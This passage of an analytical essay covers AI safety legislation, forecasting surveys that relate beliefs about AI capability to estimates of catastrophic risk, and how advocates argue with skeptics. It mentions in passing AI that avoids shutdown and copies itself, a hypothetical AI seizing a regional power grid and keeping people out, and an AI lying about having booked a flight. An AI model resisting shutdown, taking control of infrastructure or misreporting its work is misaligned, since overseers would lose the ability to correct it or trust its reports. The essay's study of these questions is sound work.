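California passed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, in 2025, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* says the law requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety plans and report the most serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. It has no shutdown requirement or compulsory audit, but it keeps the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, so Newsom evidently did not object to every use of such a threshold. The law's heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

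New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows SB 53 but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois legislators took up the subject in SB 315.

The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing such laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge them in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the laws stand unless a court or Congress overrides them. The order cited a race with America's adversaries as the reason for the policy and did not claim that AI is harmless.

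Opponents of regulation still talk about math. On a podcast in February 2026, Horowitz retold the story of his conversation with the Biden official (Horowitz, Diamandis and colleagues, 2026, *Ben Horowitz*). The first topic listed in the episode's title is "RSI", or recursive self-improvement, which people who think AI is only autocomplete would be unlikely to discuss. In July, a16z replayed a conversation with David Sacks that covered open source, export controls and the race with China (Horowitz, Andreessen and colleagues, 2026, *Replay 2025*).

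The argument about China dates back to at least 2023, though, when an essay by Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that the a16z campaign site against SB 1047 said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development". The argument has become more prominent in federal policy, but it did not replace the slogans, since the same people were using both from the beginning.

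Unlike the slogans, the argument that regulation would help China catch up assumes that AI is powerful, because a country would lose little by falling behind in mere autocomplete. The argument is stronger against rules that slow developers down more. The United States could lose its lead if it halted training, whereas publishing a safety plan takes little time or money. Some safety rules would even help in a race. SB 1047 would have required developers to protect their models against theft, which a16z listed as a burden in the same letter that warned about Chinese competitors catching up.

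## How beliefs about capability relate to estimates of risk

Andreessen expects AI to transform the world but dismisses the fear that it will kill everyone, while Marcus expects much less of AI and still worries about catastrophe. So expecting less of AI doesn't always go with seeing less risk. Two people are too few to show whether it usually does, but surveys and forecasting studies can help answer that, and can help show how much of the disagreement about risk is explained by different expectations of AI.

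### Two probabilities in one estimate

An estimate of the risk from advanced AI combines two judgments:

$$P(\text{catastrophe from advanced AI})=P(\text{it arrives})\times P(\text{catastrophe}\mid\text{it arrives})$$

Suppose one person thinks advanced AI has a 50% chance of arriving this century and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, which gives an overall risk of 0.5%. A second person puts these chances at 90% and 20%, which gives 18%. The second estimate is 36 times the first. Their figures for arrival differ by a factor of 1.8, and their figures for the risk after arrival differ by a factor of 20. If the first person adopted the second's figure for arrival, their overall estimate would rise only to 0.9%.

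Ratios are clearer than percentage points here because they don't depend on which belief changes first. The two estimates are 17.5 points apart. If the first person changes their mind about arrival first, that change accounts for 0.4 points of the gap. If they change their mind about the conditional risk first, their estimate rises from 0.5% to 10%, and the change about arrival then accounts for the remaining 8 points. In either order, changing their mind about arrival multiplies the estimate by 1.8.

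The formula leaves out catastrophes caused by less advanced AI, such as an attacker using a chatbot. It also doesn't define "advanced", and the definition matters a great deal.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides catastrophic risk into four probabilities. It reports published estimates of the overall risk ranging from 0% (Yann LeCun) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky), with Geoffrey Hinton at about 50%. But its figures for the four probabilities are rough guesses chosen to match such totals, so researchers have to ask people about each probability separately to learn where they disagree.

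### What each side expects of AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast dangers to humanity and tried to persuade one another. They included experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with very good records in earlier forecasting contests. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction by then. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%.

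Experts and superforecasters disagreed much less in their forecasts for the near future. Experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. Both dates proved too late. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long range.

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller study to find out why the two sides disagreed. The study, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), brought together 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, most of whom worked on AI safety or knew the subject well. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse so severe that humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

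They also forecast "powerful AI", which would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains. Dividing the first forecast by the second gives a rough figure for the conditional risk:

| Group median | Skeptics | Concerned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI arrives by 2100 | 90% | 88% | 0.98 |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
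| Implied risk if powerful AI arrives | 0.13% | 22.7% | 170 |

The last row is approximate, because it divides one median by another and assumes that only powerful AI could cause such a catastrophe. Still, doubt that powerful AI will arrive explains none of the gap in this table, since the skeptics were slightly more confident than the concerned group that it would. Few of these risk skeptics can have doubted that AI would become powerful within the century.

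The skeptics did expect AI to gain power much more slowly than the concerned group did. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never". Skeptics argued that AI might master 95% of cognitive tasks and still need people for an important remainder, that robots would lag behind software, and that businesses would be slow to adopt AI. They gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be in wide use, compared with 4% in the concerned group. One skeptic made a version of the autocomplete argument, calling language models "models of language, not digital hyperhumanoid Machiavellis".

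How much of the gap in risk estimates comes from beliefs about capability depends on how one defines advanced AI. Suppose it means AI far beyond humans in every relevant domain, and that skeptics give this a 5% chance by 2100 while the concerned group gives it 88%. That difference would explain a factor of 17.6 of the gap, leaving a factor of about 9.5 for everything else. The 5% is invented, but the example shows how two people can agree about "powerful AI" and still have very different capabilities in mind.

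The groups also disagreed about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned group's median was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%, and the two ranges did not overlap. This difference does not seem to explain much of the disagreement about risk, because participants were split on what such growth would mean. Ten thought it would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took very fast growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI.

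Much of the disagreement was about timing. Participants also estimated the chance of a broader set of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population and very low human well-being. The concerned group put the chance of such an outcome before 2100 at 35%, and the skeptics put it at 7.6%. Over the next thousand years, the figures were 40% and 30%. Nobody has a track record of forecasting that far ahead, so the near-agreement may not mean much. Still, the skeptics' answers show that people can give a very low estimate for this century without believing that AI is harmless.

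### Evidence that would move them

The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31 hours. They read background material, argued online and held video calls in which each had to summarize the other's view. After eight weeks, the skeptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Not all of this change came from the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to how governments and the public responded after GPT-4 came out. Rosenberg and colleagues found that both groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement.

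The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their estimates. For each question, they forecast the answer and how each possible answer would affect their view of the risk. The researchers then calculated how much closer together or further apart each skeptic and concerned participant should expect to end up. These are the results for the median pair on each question:

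| Question | Expected change in disagreement |
|---|---|
| Will METR or a similar group find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown? | 5.4% less |
| A question about progress in robotics | 2.8% less |
| A question about AI that writes AI software | 1.6% less |
| A question about AI coding | 1.0% more |
| A question about AI solving new mathematics problems | 1.6% more |
| Will at least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates? | 10.3% more |

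Ordinary progress in capability would do little to settle the disagreement. AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics, but the participants' forecasts gave no reason to expect this to bring their estimates of risk closer together. A capability that would let AI escape control mattered more. The median skeptic would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if METR found such a capability, but gave that finding only a 1% chance. Most of the expected convergence came from the median concerned participant, who would lower their estimate from 25% to about 23% if no such evidence appeared by the deadline.

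The groups answered the last question in the table differently because they trusted different people. The concerned group would worry much less if the alignment researchers did, while seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not change their estimates at all.

### How much faster progress adds

If people's expectations of AI strongly affect their estimates of risk, the same person should give a much higher estimate when told to assume fast progress. The institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In May and June 2026 it asked panelists to estimate the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, assuming either slow or rapid progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one it matches or surpasses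 the best people at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

This is the clearest evidence that capability beliefs matter, but it also suggests a limit to how much they explain. Suppose two people accept the median expert's figures for 2100 and treat slow progress as the only alternative to the rapid scenario. If one gives the rapid scenario a 10% chance and the other gives it 60%, their overall risk estimates are 2.8% and 6.8%. Even this large disagreement about progress changes the estimate by a factor of only 2.4. The estimates of the skeptics and concerned participants of 2023 differed by a factor of 167, though on a question about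 a much worse outcome.

The scenarios describe progress only to 2030. A panelist who assumes slow progress until then can still expect very capable AI in 2060, which may be why the estimate for 2100 under the slow scenario is as high as 2%.

Another test is whether estimates of risk rise when expectations of AI do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports on a 2023 survey, by the research group AI Impacts, of people who had published at leading AI conferences. They expected human-level performance 13 to 48 years sooner, depending on the question, than a similar pool had 14 months earlier. They also expected 21 of 32 shorter-term milestones sooner. Estimates of risk did not jump as well, which suggests that expected dates don't drive them. A majority gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control, just as in 2022. Between 38% and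 51% gave at least 10%, depending on the wording.

This is decent but limited evidence against a tight link. The two surveys compared groups, not the same individuals, and a majority can stay above 5% even if many people in it raise their estimates. A researcher who already expected AI to arrive this century could also bring the date forward by 20 years without having reason to change their estimate of the total risk.

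### Beliefs that go together in the same person

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for links between beliefs held by the same person. He emailed a survey to 1,090 people in AI and received 111 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics. Only 27% agreed that existing machine learning methods could produce AGI, which he defined as AI better than the best human scientists at research in science and engineering, so most respondents doubted this or were unsure. Yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

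Some of the other beliefs were correlated. People who thought future AIs would be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI. People who expected drives for self-preservation to emerge tended to take the risks more seriously. Field calls these outlooks "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent". The belief that existing methods can produce AGI was not among the five beliefs with the strongest correlations.

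That suggests that these respondents' beliefs about control predicted their worry better than their beliefs about whether current methods would succeed. The statement "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" correlated with other beliefs, but it is a poor measure of capability beliefs because it combines two claims. Someone who thinks AGI is 50 years away but still worth worrying about has to disagree with it.

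Even within Field's two outlooks, people can accept some beliefs without accepting the rest. He found that 43% of respondents thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

### What the public expects

LEAP also surveys about 1,400 members of the American public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May that are easiest to read alongside those from the later survey:

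| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year when AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Share expecting AI to have a positive overall effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Median chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |

The public expects the slowest progress and is the least hopeful about AI's overall effect, which suggests that doubting AI's abilities does not simply reassure people. Yet the public gives a major accident or attack half the probability that superforecasters do. Superforecasters expect the fastest progress, the most benefit and the most accidents. "Concern about AI" covers several different opinions, and people can be pessimistic about jobs or relationships without expecting a disaster.

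These are separate totals for three groups, so they can't show whether individuals who expect less of AI worry more or less. The pattern within each group can even be the opposite of the pattern between groups. Suppose 80 of 100 experts think AI is very capable, and 30% of those 80 are worried, compared with 10% of the other 20, for a total of 26 worried experts. Among 100 members of the public, suppose only 40 think AI is very capable, and 60% of them are worried, compared with 40% of the rest, for a total of 48. Fewer members of the public think AI is very capable and more of them are worried, yet in both groups the people who think AI is very capable are more likely to be worried. A poll could avoid this problem by reporting how worried people are at each level of belief about what AI can do.

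This sample also doesn't represent everyone who says "it's only autocomplete", because most participants had been unusually engaged in earlier research. Weighting them to match the US population can't fully correct for that.

### Who answers and what they are asked

Many of these figures depend on who agreed to take part. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the domain experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long treated AI as a major danger. About 10% of the people Field contacted responded, and most of the safety researchers who did came from a fellowship program in AI safety. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate among people at a Harvard book talk on AI risk rose from 50% before the talk to 70% after it, but people who choose to attend such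 a talk are a poor guide to what others think.

The definition of "catastrophe" can matter even more. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. LEAP's median expert gave 1% or less for 2030, even assuming rapid progress, but LEAP's definition requires more than 800 million deaths. The MIT panel's definition, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), requires only more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

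Survey results about capability can also be misreported, and the questions misread. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally reported that experts gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance. But the experts had been asked what share of the panel would later choose that scenario as the best description of events. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, argues that many respondents probably misread the long, complicated question. Someone who thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance, but expects panelists to disagree about what happened, could reasonably answer 20%. The institute corrected its wording and maintained that its main findings stood.

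People are especially bad at putting numbers on unlikely events. In a public survey connected with the 2022 tournament, rewording the question moved the median estimate of extinction risk from 5% to 1 in 15 million. Forecasters handle small numbers better, but the ratio between two groups' estimates can still depend heavily on whether medians or means are compared. In the 2023 study, the concerned group's final median was 167 times the skeptics', but its mean was only about 52 times theirs, because a few skeptics gave figures as high as 2%. People who give low estimates also aren't always unconcerned. One skeptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

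A single risk estimate also doesn't show how much the person giving it knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is between 1 in 6 and 4 in 6, and CSET recommends reporting both figures. A capability skeptic and a worried researcher might disagree mainly about how high the risk could plausibly be, which wouldn't be clear if each gave only an average.

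The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, so their records don't show which group is right about the long run either.

### Which belief comes first

If a good survey did find that people who think AI is weak see less risk, there would be at least three possible explanations. The most natural is that doubting AI's capability makes people less worried about it. The influence could also run the other way. People who already find AI catastrophe absurd might pay more attention to AI's mistakes in counting letters than to successful cyberattacks, and so conclude that AI is weak, while people who are afraid might uncritically believe companies' claims about what AI can do. Or a third factor, such as distrust of the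 technology industry, could make someone doubt both the products and the warnings.

The same problem affects Field's explanation of his results. He found that respondents who knew more about AI safety were less likely to call the risks overstated, and he suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than people, 15% thought that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But people who worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. The link is also weak. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that most goals give an AI reason to protect itself, had a correlation of −0.23 with calling the risks overstated, which means it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that answer.

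Friends and colleagues may influence both people's beliefs about AI capability and their estimates of risk. In the 2023 study, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds about the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because people expect trusted peers to change their minds for good reasons, but can't rule out conformity.

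Following the same people over time would help show whether beliefs about capability affect estimates of risk. In LEAP, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely importance in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, and both groups raised their ratings on average. If researchers also had each person's estimate of catastrophic risk from both dates, they could check whether the people who raised their ratings also raised their risk estimates. Even then, the same news could have changed both beliefs separately. To isolate the effect of capability beliefs, researchers would have to give a random half of participants evidence about what AI can do, without any argument about danger, and then ask everyone about the risk.

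## How safety advocates address people who doubt AI works

When safety advocates talk to people who think AI is only autocomplete, they try to change that opinion and also argue that AI poses a risk even if it is right. These approaches address different premises of the skeptic's argument: (1) AI is only a predictor; (2) nothing of that kind could do what a catastrophe requires; (3) a catastrophe would require superhuman AI with goals of its own; and (4) nothing needs to be done today if today's systems are too weak.

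| Approach | Leaves alone | Attacks | Commits the speaker to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional framing ("if the companies succeed") | 1, 2 and 3 | 4 | A claim about what powerful AI would do, and a chance of its arriving that is high enough to prepare for |
| Pointing to what developers say they are building | 1, 2 and 3 | 4 | Taking the companies' plans seriously |
| Concessive framing ("even if it is overhyped") | 1, and the failures cited in 2 | 3 | A danger that limited or unreliable AI could cause |
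| Starting from harms already seen | 1, 2 and 3 | 4, but only by giving another reason to act | Dealing with those harms for their own sake |
| Demonstrating current systems | 1, 3 and 4 | 2 | The demonstration being typical of what the system does |
| Contesting the skepticism directly | 3 and 4 | 1 or 2 | Claims about present AI that anyone can check |

### "If the companies succeed"

The best example of conditional framing is *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which lists points of agreement between two groups whose forecasts of how far AI will go are very different. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought them together after a workshop in July 2025, where he and others had spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Asterisk published the statement that November.

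The group defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and that does virtually everything people do, only faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that if anyone develops and deploys such AI within the next decade, things "would not be normal at all". Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect this. They think strong AGI would have to come from a slow process of real-world testing, and that its arrival within ten years would mean their view had failed.

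This agreement was easier to reach than it looks, because the definition of strong AGI already includes most of what makes it alarming. But it led to a list of policies that both sides support: independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and monitoring for any company whose AI is improving rapidly in secret. The two sides still disagree about the long run. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why a "middle ground" between the two forecasts is hard to find.

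Conditional framing suits a skeptic who thinks today's methods won't lead to general AI. When Field asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one answered, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Another said it was the assumption that people who warn of catastrophe mean only language models. Both answers could be right. However, a skeptic can accept the conditional and still put the chance of strong AGI at one in a million, which would make hardly any preparation worthwhile.

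Advocates often try to make the "if" seem more likely by citing what developers say they are trying to build. The joint statement says that OpenAI and Anthropic are "explicitly planning to automate their own jobs as fast as possible", and that major companies claim they will reach superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. Coxon's September 2026 thread made the same appeal. But a plan is evidence of what a company wants rather than what it can do, and people who already think the companies exaggerate will see these claims as more exaggeration.

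### "Even if it is overhyped"

In his first reaction to Coxon, quoted by Talking Points Memo, Gary Marcus said Coxon was "exaggerating what AI is likely to do anytime soon", but called his account a "disconcerting (and plausible)" view of how people at the two companies think. Marcus had been saying for years that AI was overrated, which makes his concession more credible.

*AI 2027* made a more surprising concession in the joint statement, agreeing that even at the end of 2029 an AI system might be unable to reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website, and might then lie about having done it. Both sides also want to keep current AI from controlling data centers, nuclear weapons or government decisions by itself, which makes sense whether one thinks AI is powerful or merely unreliable.

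Concessions about what AI can't do can go out of date, so advocates who make them have to be ready to withdraw them. The group also expected that in early 2029 AI systems would still be unable to discover new science independently. That already looks doubtful because AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics, although people can argue about what counts as independent.

Josh Marshall, the founder of the American political news site Talking Points Memo, was doubtful about AI but did not dismiss the warnings. In *Inside a Perfect Storm*, his first post there on Coxon, he recalled that many observers regard talk of extinction as part of the "AI hype machine". He summed up the industry's pitch as the claim that AI is awesome, that we must build it quickly, and that it might also wipe us out. But he thought this warning "seems different", mostly because many more people were reacting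 to it.

After reading Marcus, he criticized left-leaning writers who were "reflexively saying, I don't buy it". He shared some of their suspicion but thought this response fitted too easily with what they already assumed about the industry. He didn't accept the forecasts of extinction either. He mocked insiders who call themselves "an under 10% guy" or "a 50+ guy", and wrote that they have no framework for such numbers and know little about the fields that the disasters they predict would come from.

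He did accept that developers are rapidly building systems that act on information much faster than people can, and that often do things their makers didn't intend. He asked readers to imagine an AI that took over the electrical grid in the Pacific Northwest and kept everyone else out. He thought people would probably get the grid back, but that the takeover would still be "pretty catastrophic".

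By September 11, in Talking Points Memo's *Monitoring the AI Apocalypse*, Marshall was calling talk of extinction "a big distraction", because it draws people into arguing about how a language model could make a deadly germ without laboratory staff. He still wanted oversight, and compared the situation to a Manhattan Project run by a few private companies, with a trillion-dollar prize for the first to build a bomb, no safety rules and no government official allowed to look inside. Someone who doubts that they will succeed can still accept this comparison, because it depends on what the companies are trying to do and how little outsiders can see.

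Marshall had doubts about the industry's motives and about extinction, but he never claimed that AI doesn't work. His posts suggest that a concession from a critic he respected helped stop him from dismissing a warning, but we can't tell from them whether it would have the same effect on someone who thinks chatbots are useless.

### Starting from present harms

In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, began an $8 million advertising campaign called "Protect What's Human". According to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), the campaign targeted voters in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, where the institute said people were already feeling AI's economic impact. A joint declaration on the website of The Elders, a group of former world leaders, similarly warns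 that AI's harms are "already visible, and expanding rapidly".

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and have trouble caring about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They therefore recommend talking about AI's effects on jobs and children. They expect that if enough people worry about these effects, the public will demand regulation that would also reduce the more extreme risks.

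All three of their explanations are psychological and leave out the possibility that many listeners reject talk of extinction because they think AI is too weak to cause it. Starting from present harms may work with such people, since someone can think a chatbot is incompetent and also expect an employer to replace her with it. But hearing about those harms gives her no reason to change her mind about catastrophe. A law that keeps chatbots away from children wouldn't make companies test whether a model can help someone build a virus, so advocates who want such tests would have to argue for them separately.

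### Showing people, and arguing back

In 2026 the journalist Jesse Singal accused parts of the left of "artificial intelligence denialism", then answered his critics in *A Response To Critics Of My AI Article*. He was writing about jobs and the economy, not catastrophe, but the dispute shows what happens when someone directly attacks doubts about AI's capabilities.

As part of his answer, he asked ChatGPT for a photorealistic picture of an ape protecting its favorite toaster in the Texas desert and got one in under 20 seconds. He argued that someone who heard the process described in small steps would insist that it couldn't produce such a picture. The example vividly exposes the redescription fallacy.

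The writer Osita Nwanevu replied that it matters whether language models really think, because the answer affects which jobs they can take. He wanted to know whether AI can be a doctor or only a tool for doctors. Singal asked which definition of thinking he was using, and Nwanevu said he had none, which was why he considered the philosophical debate important. Singal answered that what goes on inside the system doesn't matter if it does the work as well as a person paid to do it.

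I think Singal is right about tasks that people have tested. If a model translates as well as a translator, an employer may not care how. But Nwanevu has a point about tasks that nobody has tested, because a system that has memorized answers will fail in places where one that has learned a general method will succeed. Singal's own customer service example shows the problem. He says that automated phone agents are now about as fluent as human ones, but also that the last one he spoke to gave him false information.

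Freddie deBoer, another critic of AI hype, asked Singal whether it was "denialism" to point out that AI executives' short-term predictions keep failing, that models keep making things up, and that small practical problems have often ruined forecasts about new technology. These are mostly reasons to expect slow adoption, and slow adoption wouldn't hold back an attacker.

A demonstration can also answer the wrong objection. In Digital Liturgies' *About that viral AI article*, an editor says friends often ask him whether he has seen what the latest models can do. He usually hasn't, but his objection is that he doesn't want to live in the world their makers describe. He compares the question to showing someone who laments violence how sleek a gun is. A commenter replied that he was confidently declaring the purring at the door to be a dozen housecats and not a lion. The commenter is right that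 people who dislike AI should still find out what it can do. But an advocate who wants to discuss danger would do better to demonstrate something dangerous, such as an attack on a simulated network, than to show a picture of an ape.

### Warnings as advertising

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's advertised powers but presents them as dangers. On this view, someone who warns that AI may soon outwit humanity is repeating the industry's marketing. In September 2026 The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* similarly argued that AI companies keep telling people AI could kill everyone because "it excites investors". Prospect introduced Ball's essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, by claiming that the AI industry itself had imposed the extinction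 story.

The objection is strongest when a warning is vague. Fortune (2026) criticized Coxon's posts for naming no leaders who should step down and proposing no legislation. It quoted the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and wanted specific instances of negligence that somebody could correct. Her request was fair, since a reader can't check a general statement that insiders are afraid.

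Swoboda and colleagues question whether talk of extinction caused the investment boom. They think it more likely that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that the resulting rush to build more powerful AI made people worry. Their explanation fits the order of events, but it doesn't rule out that talk of extinction also contributed to the boom to a lesser extent.

Advocates can also reply by pointing to the policies they ask for, since an advertiser doesn't normally want the government to slow down the product. Marshall reports that Coxon called for regulation, or at least an agreement, to slow the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic. A company's warning deserves more suspicion if the company opposes every rule the warning would justify.

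Concessive framing largely avoids the problem of promoting AI products, because calling chatbots unreliable doesn't help sell them. Conditional framing carries more of this risk, because a listener may remember "superintelligence" and forget the "if". This is one reason for advocates to say how likely they think superintelligence is.

### Retreats and insincere concessions

The Digital Liturgies post quotes deBoer's complaint about a "constant two-step". People make enormous claims for AI, he says, and when someone points out its limits, they reply, "Well let's be realistic now!" He was complaining about AI's promoters, but a safety advocate can do the same thing by saying that AI will probably kill everyone by 2030 and then, when challenged, saying only that it might damage a power grid.

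Advocates who have made a modest claim all along aren't retreating when they repeat it. Coxon and Hubinger, for example, distinguished present risks from future ones when they raised the alarm. The easiest way to spot advocates who retreat to a modest claim while still relying on a bold one is to check whether their demands become more modest too. A risk to power grids may justify security rules and tests, but an advocate who retreats to that risk and still demands a worldwide halt to AI development is using the modest claim to support a policy that requires the bold one.

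Advocates can also change their forecasts openly. When Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen published *AI 2027*, their median dates for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031, respectively. In the joint statement seven months later, they gave 2030, 2035 and 2033. A skeptic can fairly treat the change as evidence that the first dates were too early, but can't accuse the forecasters of hiding it.

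Openness won't satisfy someone who distrusts advocates' whole style of thinking. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer complains that Scott Alexander, near the end of a careful essay on embryo screening, casually wondered whether people would still be growing old and getting diabetes in 2070. deBoer thinks the best bet is that tomorrow will be more or less like today. That is usually a good bet, but it is little help in predicting rare disasters, since it would also have been a good bet on almost every day before the 1918 pandemic. His complaint about Alexander is harder to answer, because an advocate who makes large claims about AI in passing, without the evidence he would demand on any other subject, gives skeptics a good reason not to trust him.

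A concession can also be dishonest. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 would be lying if they said "You're right, it's overhyped," but they could honestly say "Even if AI is overhyped, we should test it," because that doesn't assert that AI is overhyped. It is less clear whether an advocate is being dishonest if they privately fear extinction but talk only about jobs because jobs do better in polls. Trippenbach and colleagues say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, but they recommend leading with other subjects.

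The advocates openly published their strategy of stressing the reasons their audience cares about, as politicians often do. It is fair to recommend a policy for a reason one doesn't find most important, provided that the reason is true and the policy really serves it. It becomes misleading if the listener would oppose the policy on learning its main purpose. The strategy is also risky in practice, because a skeptic who discovers what the advocate really thinks will have been right to suspect a hidden agenda. The joint statement avoided this by recording disagreements. It said that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but added that the *AI 2027* side agreed "only barely".

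### What experiments have measured

Studies of AI warnings measure at least three things: how worried people are, what they believe AI can do, and what they want done about it. A message can change one of these without changing the others.

The largest experiments, reported by Hoes and Gilardi (2025) in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether stories about extinction make people worry less about present problems. Between February and June 2024, they ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none.

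The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which participants considered more likely than extinction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (P = 0.051). This effect did not appear in the larger third experiment.

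This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation, at least in the first few minutes. It doesn't show how institutions respond, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the finding but points out that research funding and regulators' attention could still shift. Marshall's complaint that talk of extinction makes public debate worse is a separate issue.

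Beliefs about capability are harder to measure. Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a particular harm. They acknowledge that the answers may combine people's views of what AI can do with their views of how likely and how bad the harm would be. Someone could give a higher answer after reading the headlines without thinking ChatGPT was any more capable.

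For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 815 Americans before and after they read a packet of articles. Among other things, the survey covered whether AI would be as good as human doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years. Articles warning of severe dangers substantially changed readers' perceptions overall, though only 97 people in the final sample read them. It made little or no difference whether neutral articles described AI in human terms, such as how models "think", or in mechanical ones. If that holds outside the experiment, advocates can drop the human terms that annoy skeptics without losing much.

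Experts may be harder to persuade. Field gave the AI experts in his survey short readings about AI risk and found no significant change in their beliefs. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that at the Harvard book talk mentioned earlier, nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates of the risk, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. But the study had no control group, and one of its two authors, Nate Soares, was the speaker.

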